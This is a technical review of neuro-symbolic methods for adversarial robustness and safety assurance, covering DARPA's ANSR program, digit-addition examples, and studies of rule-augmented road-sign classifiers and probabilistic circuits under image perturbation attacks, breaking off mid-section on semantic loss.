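# Neuro-symbolic methods for adversarial robustness and safety assurance

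## What is claimed for neuro-symbolic AI, and what do the terms mean?

Neuro-symbolic AI combines neural networks with explicit symbolic knowledge, such as logical rules, a graph of facts or a computer program. A neural network learns from examples and copes well with raw input like camera images, but nobody can tell from its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) why it gave a particular answer. People can inspect a symbolic system's rules and prove things about them, but the rules work only on clean symbols, which a photograph doesn't contain. In a neuro-symbolic system, the network and the symbolic knowledge jointly produce or constrain the answer. Michel-Delétie and Sarker, in *Neuro-Symbolic methods for Trustworthy AI*, trace the idea to a 1943 paper in which McCulloch and Pitts modelled neural connections with propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". They say the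 field became a distinct area of study in the 1990s.

In June 2022 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, asked for proposals for a program on this combination, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR). Learning from data alone, DARPA (2022) argued, lacks transparency and robustness, while engineers can give assurances about symbolic systems but those systems cope badly with the uncertainty of the real world. DARPA's *ANSR*, the program's own description, counts a system as trustworthy if it meets these conditions:

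- it is robust to "domain-informed and adversarial perturbations";
- it has the support of an assurance framework that creates and analyzes heterogeneous evidence for safety and risk assessments;
- it is predictable with respect to some specification and models of fitness.

The definition reflects DARPA's suspicion that several limitations of machine learning follow from its inability to take in contextual and background knowledge, and from the practice of treating each data set as an independent, uncorrelated input. Real observations are often correlated because the same causal mechanism produced them. For example, a driver who sees a motorway speed limit sign in a car park will doubt the sign, but a classifier that processes each camera frame separately has no contextual knowledge with which to check its reading.

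Another complaint is that defects in trained networks are hard to repair. Methods for finding them have improved, but the remedy is still to retrain, which may neither remove the defect nor help the network generalize. Engineers can add a monitor that switches control to a simple fallback when something looks wrong. This keeps the vehicle safe, but a brittle network triggers the fallback so often that it interferes with the mission.

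The definition contains two separate claims. The robustness claim is that explicit rules make a system harder to fool with manipulated inputs. The evidence claim is that symbolic reasoning can analyze mixed evidence (tests, proofs, simulations, expert judgment) for safety and risk assessments. The two are easy to confuse because both rely on logic, but either could be true without the other. In the robustness claim, the rules are part of the system that recognizes the road sign, whereas in the evidence claim they operate on statements about a system, which might be an ordinary neural network or something other than AI, such as a bridge. Predictability against a specification matters to both claims, because without a written statement of what the system should do, there is no agreed basis for deciding what counts as a successful attack or which properties to assess.

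### Adding two handwritten digits

The usual teaching example is a system that receives images of two handwritten digits and has to give their sum. The images come from MNIST, a public collection, and *XLOG* (2026), a paper on a faster engine for neuro-symbolic programs, still calls the task canonical. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, solved it with a two-line program. One line declares a neural network that turns an image into ten probabilities, one for each digit from 0 to 9. The other line defines addition: images X and Y have the total Z if X shows the digit N1, Y shows the digit N2, and Z is N1 + N2.

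The neural part of such a system is the perception network. The named intermediate facts that it outputs, here "this is a 0" or "this is a 7", are concepts. The addition line is the rule layer, the symbolic part that computes or constrains the final answer from the concepts. Since the network gives probabilities and not verdicts, the rule layer adds up the probability of every pair of digits that yields a given total s:

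P(total = s) = Σ P(first digit = a) × P(second digit = b), over all pairs with a + b = s.

Manhaeve and colleagues work out whether an image of a 0 and an image of a 1 add up to 1. Only the pairs 0 + 1 and 1 + 0 give that sum, so the program discards the larger digits. Suppose the network gives the first image a probability of 0.8 for "0" and 0.1 for "1", and the second image 0.2 for "0" and 0.6 for "1". Then 0 + 1 contributes 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and 1 + 0 contributes 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so the probability that the digits add up to 1 is 0.50.

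Training uses only the totals, with no labels for the single digits. It minimises a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the system gave to the correct total. The formula above consists of sums and products, so it can be differentiated and the gradient passed back into the network. In the example, a small rise in the first image's probability of "0" raises the probability of the correct total by 0.6 times as much, while the same rise for "1" raises it by only 0.2 times as much. The update therefore favours "0" for the first image, even though that image has no label. The resulting digit reader also works for multi-digit numbers without further training.

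A model takes a reasoning shortcut when it obeys the rules and answers correctly but its concepts do not have their intended meanings. According to *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026), digit addition is provably free of reasoning shortcuts. Many other tasks do not have this guarantee.

A system can add exactly and still misread the digits. *Casper* (2026), which presents a layer that guarantees outputs satisfy a constraint, therefore distinguishes consistency from accuracy. Consistency is the share of cases in which the predicted digits add up to the predicted total, and accuracy is the share in which the predicted total is correct. As a reference point for long sums, the paper takes a digit reader that is right 99.5% of the time and estimates its accuracy on a sum of n digits as 0.995 to the power n. That is 99% for two digits,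 about 73% for 64 and less than 1% for 1,024. A system that adds exactly would have perfect consistency at all three lengths.

The same goes for an attack. Suppose someone alters the first image in a way that swaps its two probabilities, to 0.1 for "0" and 0.8 for "1". The probability of the total 1 drops from 0.50 to 0.22, and the total 2 now has a probability of at least 0.48. The rule layer adds the altered digit correctly, and the alteration breaks no rule because any two digits have a valid sum. Rules can protect a system only if they exclude some combinations of concepts, and addition alone excludes none.

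### Where the rules act

The digit program is only one way to combine rules with a neural network. *A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations* (Renkhoff, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes systems in which symbolic knowledge guides the network's training, others in which it constrains the network's predictions, and others in which the network extracts symbols for a reasoner to work on. These differences matter a good deal for security, as the digit task shows.

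To use rules in training a network that outputs two digits and their total, developers add a penalty to the loss whenever the three outputs disagree with arithmetic. Gradient-based training needs smooth functions, so they first relax the logic into a differentiable form, such as fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. The penalty applies only during training, so no rule remains in the finished system and an attacker faces a plain neural network. The network may have learned to respect arithmetic most of the time, but nothing stops it from answering "3, 5, total 9".

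Rules applied at prediction time stay in place, in an extra layer between the network and the answer that removes or replaces any output that breaks them. Renkhoff and colleagues give the example of a safety shield for a control system that learns by trial and error. Engineers derive the shield from a specification in temporal logic (a logic of what must hold over time). The shield checks each action the network proposes and substitutes a safe one if necessary. Engineers can also put the shield in front of the network, so that the network can choose only among safe actions. In the digit example, such a layer would block "3, 5, total 9" but let "3, 5, total 8" through, even if the second image showed a 6.

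A full program over concepts, such as the two-line program above, computes the total itself instead of having the network output it. An attacker who wants a different answer has to change the concepts, and a person who doubts the answer can inspect them.

The symbolic knowledge in any of these designs may be wrong. Renkhoff and colleagues discuss an image recognizer that uses a knowledge graph, a network of facts about how categories relate, to name kinds of objects it had no training pictures for. The recognizer tolerated some noise in the graph, but with a random graph its answers were close to random guesses.

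### Attacks, budgets and guarantees

An adversarial perturbation is a small change that an attacker makes to an input so that the system makes an error. DARPA does not define "domain-informed" perturbations, but they are presumably changes that the operating environment could produce, such as dirt on a lens or fog.

To make "small" precise, researchers usually give the attacker a norm-bounded budget. If x is the original input, the attacker may add any change δ whose size, written ‖δ‖, is at most some number ε. Under the L∞ norm, size is the largest change to any single pixel, so with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.1, the attacker may shift every pixel by up to a tenth of the full range. Under the L2 norm, size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which lets the attacker concentrate the change in a few pixels. These budgets are mathematically convenient but only loosely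 related to physical attacks. Tape on a road sign, for example, changes a small patch by a lot, so it falls outside any tight L∞ budget.

A white-box attacker knows the network's structure and weights, and can compute which pixel changes increase the error fastest. An adaptive attacker designs the attack with knowledge of the defense. White-box attackers of ordinary networks are often adaptive too, but in a neuro-symbolic system an attacker can have complete access to the perception network and still not account for the rules. Such an attacker may forge the concept "octagon" and then fail because a rule rejects an octagon that isn't red. An adaptive attacker knows the rule and forges the color as well. Stopping attackers who ignore the rules is therefore weak evidence that a system can stop adaptive ones.

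A backdoor attack happens earlier, when the attacker plants altered examples in the training data. The trained model then behaves normally until a particular trigger, such as a small yellow square, appears in the input.

Most experiments report an attack success rate, the share of inputs on which the attack works, but researchers can calculate it in different ways. Suppose a model classifies 95 of 100 test images correctly, and an attack causes it to misclassify 25 of those 95. One researcher might divide 25 by 95 and report 26%. Another might include the five images the model already got wrong, divide by all 100, and report 30%. A third might count only the cases in which the model gave the specific wrong answer the attacker wanted, and report a much lower rate.

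Renkhoff and colleagues distinguish between testing robustness and verifying it. Testing tools generate adversarial inputs and record which cause errors, but surviving these attacks doesn't guarantee that a network is robust. Verification methods search exhaustively, solve constraints, or compute an outer bound on everything the network could output. A network is certified robust at an input x if a proof shows that its answer on x + δ equals its answer on x for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. Some certificates are exact, while others rely on random sampling and hold with a stated confidence.

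Testing gives an upper bound on a model's robustness, and proof gives a lower bound. In the imaginary case above, 70 images survived the attack, but a better attack might still spoil some of them. If a verification method can certify correct answers on 40 images, then the share on which the model withstands every attack within the budget is between 40% and 70%. A certificate covers only the budget it states, and it guarantees only that the answer stays the same, even if that answer is wrong.

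### Claims, evidence and defeaters

The evidence claim uses terms from safety engineering. An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a required property in a given use. Engineers call it a safety case when the property is safety. Its parts are claims (statements to be established), evidence (test results, proofs, simulations, expert judgment) and the inferences that connect them. A defeater is a reason to doubt any of these parts.

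The main claim in a safety argument for a delivery robot on a university campus might be that the robot fails to stop for fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000. This follows from two narrower claims, that the perception network misses fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000 at a distance of ten metres and that the rule layer orders a stop whenever the network reports a pedestrian. The evidence for the first is a test on 20,000 images of pedestrians, in which the network missed 12, or 0.6 in 1,000. The evidence for the second is a formal proof.

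Doubts can arise about the evidence, the inference or the main claim itself. If the team took all 20,000 images in daylight, the evidence has a defeater. If the robot needs twelve metres to brake on wet leaves, the inference has a defeater, because both narrower claims can be true while the main claim is false. A log of the robot repeatedly driving on towards pedestrians would count against the main claim directly, regardless of the supporting argument. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) raise a doubt specific to neuro-symbolic systems. A proof about stopping for pedestrians is about a concept named "pedestrian", and the network may have attached that name to something else.

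The example also shows why heterogeneous evidence is hard to combine. A count of misses and a formal proof have no common unit, and an expert's opinion about wet leaves has no unit. A symbolic reasoner can check whether every claim has support and whether anyone has answered each defeater, but it cannot establish that the premises are true. Renkhoff and colleagues illustrate the difference between a valid argument and a sound one with the syllogism "all animals are birds, all dogs are animals, therefore all dogs are birds." The conclusion follows from the premises, but the first premise is false. Whether daylight pictures represent a campus in November is also a question about a premise, and someone has to answer it by observation.

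### The current case, and what earlier surveys counted

*The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest recent case for the approach. The paper, which 17 researchers from universities and companies published in August 2026, came out of a seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. The researchers observe that industrial AI systems are usually assemblies of separately optimized modules with no formal guarantee about the whole, and that language models still make things up four years after the release of ChatGPT. They propose embedding sound symbolic reasoning in the learning components. RAIL stands for reasoning, assurances, interfacing (the exchange of knowledge between people and the system) and learning, and each is a scale on which one can place a design.

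The scale for assurances bears most directly on the robustness claim. At one end, networks are trained without stated requirements and have to be validated from outside. The middle of the scale covers constraints that shape training, and shield layers that give zero probability to any output that may violate a constraint. At the far end, the requirement is part of the network's architecture and is verified by design. Guarantees should get stronger toward the far end, and Chiatti and colleagues argue that inherent limits on neural assurances will keep symbolic methods essential.

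Much of their support comes from systems that few people would think of as neuro-symbolic, including language models that call external tools and Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, in which a neural network proposes steps of mathematical proofs. AlphaProof does offer a real guarantee, because it writes its proofs in Lean, a formal language whose checker rejects any invalid step. But that guarantee requires a problem stated in symbols and a checker that can recognize a correct solution. A network that reads road signs receives pixels, and no checker can compare its reading with the sign itself. AlphaProof therefore supports the robustness claim less than it might seem to. Chiatti and colleagues themselves note that assurances hold only if the assumed structure is correct, and they call assurances the most challenging dimension for industrial systems. They describe their treatment as qualitative,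 with operational criteria, formal definitions and metrics still to be developed.

Other papers also argue for robustness from how the systems are designed. *Neurosymbolic AI* (2023) lists adversarial attacks among the causes of neural failure and recommends using background knowledge as a guardrail during training rather than adding it afterwards. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) suggests that explicit constraints could make robots more robust by filtering the network's uncertainty before it leads to an unsafe movement. Both arguments are plausible, but neither is enough to determine how large the effect is or whether it holds against an attacker who knows the constraints.

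Surveys suggest that for some years few people measured such things. Michel-Delétie and Sarker searched the 2021 and 2022 proceedings of leading AI conferences for neuro-symbolic papers in which trustworthiness was a central motivation. Of the 54 they found, 52 were about interpretability, the degree to which people can understand how a system works, one was about fairness, and one was about safety. They deliberately left out papers mainly about robustness because they considered it hard to separate from general performance, so the count shows only that little of the remaining work on trust was about anything but interpretability. *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (2025) makes the same observation about assurance properties, but it cites a survey rather than adding its own count.

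Renkhoff and colleagues examined the tools available for testing neuro-symbolic systems. For the digit-addition system, they identified adversarial test generators for the perception network and a standard proof procedure for the rule layer. Such a procedure exists because propositional logic is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can always determine whether a formula is valid. For AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, they found no applicable test framework. They found few frameworks that test a neuro-symbolic system as a whole, and those were specific to particular applications. This is a problem for the robustness claim because the attack enters through the perception network and the answer comes out of the rule layer, so testing each half separately can miss what happens between them.

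## How can rules correct a network that has been fooled?

Rules connect concepts, so evidence about one concept changes what a system concludes about the others. A stop sign, for example, is red, has eight sides and carries the word STOP. If an attacker forges only the color, the shape and the word still indicate a stop sign, and the rules can use them to override the forged color. This redundancy is the main reason to expect rules to help against an attack. The correction fails if the concepts overlap too little to expose the forgery, or if the attacker can forge several of them at once.

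### A correct rule can spread an error

Teso (2020) used a restricted version of the digit task in *Does Symbolic Knowledge Prevent Adversarial Fooling?* The system sees two images, each of a digit from 1 to 4, and must name both digits. A rule requires the digits to add up to 5, so the only valid pairs are (1, 4), (2, 3), (3, 2) and (4, 1). For each valid pair, the system multiplies the probabilities of the two digits. It then rescales the products so that they add up to 1 and picks the pair with the largest one.

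Suppose the images show a 1 and a 4. The network recognizes the first digit clearly, giving "1" a probability of 0.9 and "2" a probability of 0.1. The second is much less clear, so the network gives every digit a probability of about 0.25, with "4" slightly ahead. Without the rule, the system assigns the pair (1, 4) a probability of about 0.23. With the rule, that rises to about 0.90, because the system can use the clear digit to infer the unclear one.

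An attacker then alters the first image so that "2" gets 0.9 and "1" gets 0.1. Without the rule, the system answers (2, 4), which contains one mistake. But 2 and 4 add to 6, so the rule excludes that pair and the system answers (2, 3), again with a probability of about 0.90. Both digits are now wrong, although the rule is true and the attacker never touched the second image. Teso concludes that symbolic knowledge can spread the effects of an attack. He adds that hardening one network is not enough, because an attack on any other can spread in the same way. An attacker who knows the rules might use them to plan the smallest change that produces a chosen answer.

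His result depends on how badly the network reads the second image. If it gave "4" a probability of 0.97 and "3" a probability of 0.01, while the attacked first image still had 0.1 for "1" and 0.9 for "2", the products would be 0.1 × 0.97 = 0.097 for (1, 4) and 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for (2, 3). The same rule would then correct the forged digit. A stronger attack would still narrowly succeed. With 0.01 for "1" and 0.99 for "2", the products would be 0.0097 for the true pair and 0.0099 for the false one. Without a third piece of evidence, the rule cannot show which of two contradictory digits the attacker forged, so the more extreme probability prevails.

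### Detectors that can outvote a classifier

Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, added auxiliary detectors to an ordinary network that names road signs. The detectors identify simpler facts about a sign's color, shape and content, and a rule links each detector to the answer.

A preventative rule names something the answer requires, such as "a stop sign is an octagon". If the octagon detector finds no octagon, this counts against a stop sign, while finding one adds nothing. A permissive rule names something that is enough for the answer, such as "a sign with the word STOP is a stop sign". Finding the word counts in favor of a stop sign, while its absence adds nothing. Neither kind of rule is absolute. Each has a weight, which the researchers fit to labelled examples, and the pipeline adds the weights up:

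score for "stop sign" = bias ± weight of the main classifier + weights of the permissive detectors that fire − weights of the preventative detectors that stay silent.

If the classifier answers "stop sign", its weight is added to the total; otherwise, its weight is subtracted. If the total is positive, "stop sign" is the more probable answer.

Suppose a pipeline gives a classifier a weight of 2 and an octagon detector and a word detector weights of 3 each, with no bias. An attacker alters a speed limit sign so that the classifier labels it a stop sign. The classifier contributes +2 and the octagon detector, which finds no octagon, contributes −3. The score is −1, which corresponds to a 27% probability that the sign is a stop sign, so the pipeline rejects the label. If the attacker instead puts stickers on a real stop sign and the classifier misses it, the classifier contributes −2, the octagon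 detector 0 and the word detector +3. The score is +1, which corresponds to a probability of 73%. The octagon rule alone could not have corrected this error because a preventative rule can only reject a label, so the pipeline also needs rules that can support one, such as the word rule.

Gürel and colleagues also prove that combining enough weak detectors makes a pipeline accurate. In their simplest case, the main classifier is always right on clean images and always wrong on attacked ones, and the n detectors of each kind are all equally good. Let α be the rate at which a detector's evidence counts for the right answer when it should, and ε the rate at which it counts for the wrong one. The accuracy is then at least 1 − exp(−2n(α − ε)²). With α = 0.7 and ε = 0.2, five detectors of each kind guarantee 92% accuracy and ten guarantee 99%. The proof assumes that the detectors err independently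 and, in this simple case, that they work as well on attacked images as on clean ones.

The experiments used 12 types of German traffic sign, with 3,888 test images. For the sticker attack, the researchers replaced the German stop signs with American ones and pasted the stickers onto 40 images digitally. This is how an ordinary classifier fared alone and inside the pipeline:

| Test images | Classifier alone | With detectors and rules |
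|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99.4% | 98.3% |
| Each pixel shifted by up to 4 of 255 levels | 67.3% | 85.4% |
| Up to 8 levels | 43.1% | 71.8% |
| Up to 16 levels | 13.5% | 48.9% |
| Up to 32 levels | 3.6% | 26.1% |
| Adversarial fog (stronger setting) | 34.2% | 62.8% |
| Adversarial JPEG distortion (stronger setting) | 27.0% | 63.4% |
| Altered contrast, no attacker | 57.6% | 72.4% |
| Stickers on stop signs | 5.0% | 87.5% |

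These gains are large, and accuracy on unaltered images falls by about one percentage point. The gains also cover several kinds of attack, whereas the usual defense, adversarial training (training the network on attacked images), mainly helps against the kind of attack used in training. A network trained this way against shifts of up to 8 levels scored 71.8% under attacks with that limit, the same as the plain classifier with its detectors, but only 93.7% on unaltered images. Putting this network into the pipeline raised its score under attack to 81.6%.

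The comparison favors the pipeline because the white-box attacker had access only to the main classifier. That kind of attack targets the whole of a hardened network but only one of the pipeline's several voters, and the detectors received images designed to fool the classifier. Even so, the pipeline's accuracy fell by almost 23 points between the two largest budgets, from 48.9% to 26.1%, while the classifier alone lost about ten, from 13.5% to 3.6%. Presumably the detectors were also failing, even though the attack didn't target them.

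The researchers could not compute gradients through the whole pipeline because some parts are not differentiable, so they trained a substitute network to imitate its answers and attacked the substitute. They report that the pipeline consistently beat the baselines across 46 attacks and corruptions, including attacks made this way. This is better evidence, but an attack on an imitation is usually weaker than one on the original, and this method doesn't use the rules. An adaptive attacker would alter the color, outline and lettering together. Later researchers attached mathematical certificates to pipelines of this kind, which avoids having to guess the best attack.

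### Neural probabilistic circuits

In the road sign pipeline, concepts correct a classifier's answer. In *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, Chen and Zhao (2025) study a design in which the image affects the answer only through the concepts. They group the concepts into attributes. For example, "red", "blue" and "white" are possible values of the attribute color. An attacker who forges a concept therefore gives one attribute a wrong value.

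The perception network gives a probability to each value of each attribute. The rule layer is a probabilistic circuit, a network of sums and products that represents how often classes and attribute values occur together. It learns these relationships from labelled data, so its rules are statistical and nobody has to write them by hand. From the circuit one can quickly compute the probability of a class given any combination of values. For an image x with K attributes, the probability of class y is:

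P(y | x) = Σ P(a₁ | x) × … × P(a_K | x) × P(y | a₁, …, a_K), over all combinations of values a₁, …, a_K.

The first K factors come from the perception network and together give the probability of the combination for this image. The last factor comes from the circuit. The formula is the same as the one for digit addition, except that the circuit may divide a combination's probability among several classes, whereas each pair of digits has exactly one total.

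Chen and Zhao first ask how far an attack can move the answer. They measure movement by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common. Their theorem concerns the worst attack within the budget, averaged over images:

change in the answer ≤ change in the probabilities of the combinations ≤ sum of the changes in the single attributes.

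The first inequality holds because the circuit divides the probability of each combination among the classes, and the shares add up to 1. Moving 0.1 of probability from one combination to another can therefore move at most 0.1 between classes. The second inequality assumes that the attributes are independent given the image, which lets the formula multiply their probabilities. If an attack moves the color probabilities by 0.3 and the shape probabilities by 0.1, the answer moves by at most 0.4.

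The theorem shows that the circuit cannot amplify an attack, whereas Chen and Zhao argue that the linear layer on top of the concepts in many similar models makes robustness worse. They also take the theorem to mean that robustness depends solely on the perception network and that the circuit does not reduce it. But the circuit's absence from the bound doesn't prove that the circuit is irrelevant. A circuit that gave every combination the same answer, for example, would be perfectly robust but useless. The bound also doesn't help once an attacker has completely replaced one value with another, because the change in that attribute is then 1 and the bound allows the answer to change completely too.

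### Counting the concepts that separate two classes

Chen and Zhao therefore propose a robust version that keeps the trained network and the circuit but combines their outputs differently.

The designer first collects the combinations of values that are common in the data and assigns each to its most probable class. The distance between two combinations is the number of attributes in which they differ. The smallest distance between common combinations of different classes is d_min, and it determines how many forged concepts the system can tolerate:

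r = floor((d_min − 1)/2),

where "floor" means rounding down. Each class then gets a neighborhood, made up of its own common combinations and all the rare ones that differ from them in at most r attributes. The system adds up the probability of the whole neighborhood and gives it to the class at its center. In symbols, the score of class y is

For each class c, the calculation multiplies the probability, given x, that the combination lies in the neighborhood of class c by the sum of P(y | a) over the common combinations a of that class. It then adds these products across all classes.

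Dividing the scores by their total turns them into probabilities. The method works like an error-correcting code, where a receiver replaces a garbled word with the nearest valid one. Because 2r is smaller than d_min, no combination can belong to two neighborhoods.

For example, a system might know only two signs, a stop sign (red, octagon, the word STOP) and a priority-road sign (white, diamond, blank). They differ in all three attributes, so d_min = 3 and r = 1. If an attacker forges the color of a stop sign, the system sees a white octagon with the word STOP. This is one step from the stop sign and two from the priority-road sign, so it lies in the stop sign's neighborhood and the system corrects it to a stop sign. If the attacker also forges the shape, the system sees a white diamond with the word STOP. This is one step from the priority-road sign, so the system wrongly corrects it to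 a priority-road sign.

Suppose that before the attack, the network gives each of the stop sign's three values a probability of 0.9 and each of the priority-road sign's values 0.1. The stop sign's neighborhood, where at least two of the three values are right, then has a probability of 0.972. After the attacker swaps the two color probabilities, it still has 0.828, of which 0.729 comes from the white octagon with the word STOP. In the ordinary version, the answer depends on how the circuit divides the probability of this combination, which never occurs in the training data, between the two signs. An even split of all such combinations would leave the stop sign with about 0.54. If the attacker also swaps the shape probabilities, the robust version gives 0.828 to the priority-road sign, so forging a second concept makes it confidently wrong.

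With d_min = 2, the formula gives r = 0, so the system cannot correct even one forged concept. Suppose it also has to recognize a no-entry sign (red, circle, white bar), which shares its color with the stop sign. A forged shape turns the stop sign into a red circle with the word STOP. This matches no sign, so the system could detect the error, but it could not tell which sign is the right one because the combination differs from each by one concept. Teso's digits have the same weakness, since (1, 4) and (2, 3) differ in two places and the forged pair (2, 4) differs from each in one.

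With d_min = 1, an attack doesn't even produce a contradiction. Speed limit signs for 30 and 80 share their color and shape, so changing the number turns one valid sign into another. According to Chen and Zhao, the full German traffic sign collection has d_min = 1 and r = 0.

### What the experiments tested

Chen and Zhao therefore built four data sets with larger gaps. In one, they put three MNIST digits side by side and asked for the total. They used only ten of the 1,000 possible triples, such as 6-3-7 and 9-6-8, chosen so that any two differ in every place, which gives d_min = 3. For five digits, they used ten of the 100,000 possible sequences, with d_min = 5. A third set contains artificial faces with eight attributes, such as hair color and eyeglasses, and has d_min = 4. The tolerance r is 1 for the three digits and the faces, and 2 for the five digits.

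Since ordinary addition excludes no combination of digits, the protection in these tests comes from the selection of sequences and not from the arithmetic.

For the fourth set, Chen and Zhao reached d_min = 3 by merging traffic signs into four groups: speed limits, warnings, directions and the priority-road sign. All eight speed limits from 20 to 120 count as one class. A recognizer that cannot tell 30 from 120 would be of little use in a car, so the merging removes much of what makes the real task vulnerable.

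They compared the robust version with the ordinary one and with two other models that answer from concepts. One was a concept bottleneck model, which applies a linear layer to the concepts, and the other was a deep concept reasoner, which learns logical rules over them. On unaltered images, every model was right at least 98.5% of the time. The robust version scored 99.37% on three digits, 99.51% on five, 99.95% on faces and 99.49% on traffic signs, so it lost almost no accuracy in normal use. It was also faster, because it needs the circuit only for common combinations. On five digits it took 8.6 seconds, compared with 16.5 for the ordinary version.

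The attacks were white-box and targeted the perception network. The main one was projected gradient descent, which changes the pixels in many small steps, each in the direction that increases the error most, while keeping the total change within a budget. It targeted one attribute at a time and, at the largest budgets for the digits and faces, reduced the network's accuracy on that attribute to nearly zero. On five digits, when every pixel could change by up to 0.11 of the full range, the ordinary version was right on fewer than 40% of the images and the robust version on more than 80%. An attack with an L2 budget of 11 produced a similar gap, with the ordinary version below 60% and the robust version above 80%. On the faces, both versions withstood the attacks about equally well, so grouping by class did not help there.

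Attacking more attributes tests the error-correction argument directly, and the results fit it. On three digits, the robust version's advantage over the best rival was largest, up to 45%, when the attacker targeted one digit. On five digits, it reached 37% when the attacker targeted two. These are the numbers of forged digits that the systems should tolerate. When the attacker targeted more digits, the advantage tended to shrink, although the robust version stayed ahead.

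Chen and Zhao also varied r on the five-digit set while keeping the data fixed. Accuracy under attack was highest at r = 2, the value from the formula, and lower at smaller and larger values. At r = 5 every neighborhood contains every combination, so the image no longer affects the answer. The system is then perfectly robust by the measure in the theorems, but its accuracy was 29.9% with or without an attack. A system that always answered 26 would do equally well, because three of the ten permitted sequences add up to 26.

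These attacks probably make the robust version look more robust than it is, because they try to make the attributes wrong without aiming for a particular wrong answer. On the five-digit set, a sequence with three forged digits falls into another neighborhood only if all three come from the same permitted sequence. If the wrong digits were random, that would happen once in 81 attempts. An adaptive attacker would look up the ten permitted sequences, choose one and forge three of its digits. Altering the extra digits would use up none of an L∞ budget, because the digits occupy different pixels. These tests therefore don't show how well the robust version survives an attack on its final answer.

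### How much does the comparison theorem prove?

A theorem also favors the robust version, but it is weaker evidence than the experiments. It assumes that the attributes are independent given the image and that the perception network is differentially private. Differential privacy is a data-protection method that uses random noise to hide any one person's contribution. Here it means that no change within the attacker's budget can raise or lower an output probability by more than a factor of e^ε. (This ε measures the noise guarantee, not a detector's error rate.) Under these assumptions, Chen and Zhao derive a limit of α = e^(Kε) − 1 for the robust version and α × N/2 for the ordinary one, where N is the number of possible combinations. For five digits, N is 100,000, so the ordinary version's limit is 50,000 times as high.

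This comparison is between two upper bounds, so a higher bound for the ordinary version does not show that attacks move its answers further, although Chen and Zhao construct a case in which both bounds are reached exactly. More importantly, a total variation distance cannot exceed 1, so a bound above 1 guarantees nothing. For five digits, the robust version's bound drops below 1 only if ε is less than about 0.14. In an experiment with added noise, Chen and Zhao set ε to 0.5, where the bound is about 11. The theorem therefore cannot explain why the robust version outperformed the ordinary one in that experiment, by a wide margin on the digits.

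The appendix compares the two versions more directly, but the result is even weaker. If every class's neighborhood has a probability of at least c on every image, the robust version's bound is at most 1/c times the ordinary version's. With ten classes, c cannot exceed 1/10, so this result would allow the robust version's bound to be ten times as high.

### When the detectors fail together

Redundancy pays off only if an attack that forges one concept usually leaves the others alone. Suppose an attack fools each of three detectors 10% of the time, and the system goes by the majority. If the detectors fail independently, the majority is wrong when exactly two fail or all three do:

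3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

If three detectors are each fooled on 10% of images and their failures are independent, a majority vote is wrong on 2.8% of images. If they always fail on the same images, the majority is wrong 10% of the time and the two extra detectors don't help. If half of each detector's failures come from a common cause that fools all three, and the rest are independent, the majority is wrong 5.8% of the time. An attacker who fools exactly two detectors on each chosen image could make the majority wrong on 15% of images while still fooling each detector only 10% of the time.

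The proof for the road sign pipeline needs this kind of independence for both clean and attacked images. Chen and Zhao instead assume independence given the image, which allows them to multiply probabilities but doesn't imply that an attack on the color won't also affect the shape. Their robust version can correct up to r wrong concepts regardless of why they are wrong, but correlated failures make it more likely that a single attack causes more than r errors.

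On the traffic signs, an attack aimed at any one attribute also caused a large drop in accuracy on the others, and as the attack budget grew, both versions gradually lost their advantage over the competing models. Chen and Zhao call this spread attack propagation and suspect that spurious correlations in the training data cause it. In their signs, a diamond is always white, so a network can learn to recognize white by looking for a diamond. An attack that disguises the diamond then makes it misidentify the color too.

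Chen and Zhao trained one small network per attribute, with no layers in common, and the networks still failed together because they read the same pixels and had learned from the same correlated examples. This weakens the redundancy argument. Many systems instead use a shared perception network, in which the same early layers feed every concept. An attacker who disturbs those layers disturbs every concept, and can find how to push several at once with a single gradient calculation. Chen and Zhao did not test such a network, but it should resemble the detectors that fail together more than the independent ones, so the 10% is a safer planning figure than the 2.8%.

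Chen and Zhao weakened the link between attributes by attacking a randomly chosen attribute during training and teaching the networks to recognize both the attacked and the original images. If an attack makes a white diamond look red but the training label is still "diamond", a network can no longer rely on whiteness to recognize the shape. After this training, an attack on one attribute affected recognition of the others much less, and both versions of the circuit outperformed the competing models at every attack budget. However, the improvement comes from adversarial training of the perception networks, which the competing models did not receive, so it is hard to say how much of the lead is due to the rules.

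Chen and Zhao mention a shortcut for data sets with a small d_min, listing an attribute more than once, but it has the same problem. The combinations (0, 0) and (0, 1) differ in one place, but if the second attribute appears twice they become (0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1), which differ in two. Repeating it once more gives d_min = 3, which according to the formula is enough to correct one forged concept. But if the copies come from the same network, an attacker who forges one forges them all, and the system is no safer than before. A new attribute can help if an attack on the old ones doesn't carry over to it, but someone has to label it in the training images. Gürel and colleagues suggest building detectors by other means, such as traditional computer vision techniques like edge detection. Detectors that work differently are less likely to share a weakness, although an attacker who covers part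 of the sign can still hide the same evidence from all of them.

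## Does it help to use rules only during training?

The road sign pipeline and the robust circuit apply their rules to every image. Developers can also use rules only during training and then deploy an ordinary network, which keeps the finished system simple and fast. They hope the network will learn features that fit the rules and that attackers will find those features harder to disturb.

### From a rule to a penalty

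A training penalty should fall smoothly as the network comes closer to obeying a rule. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, proposed one that many later papers build on. Imagine drawing each of the network's outputs as true or false at random, with the probability the network gave it. The semantic loss is the negative logarithm of the chance that the draw satisfies the rule:

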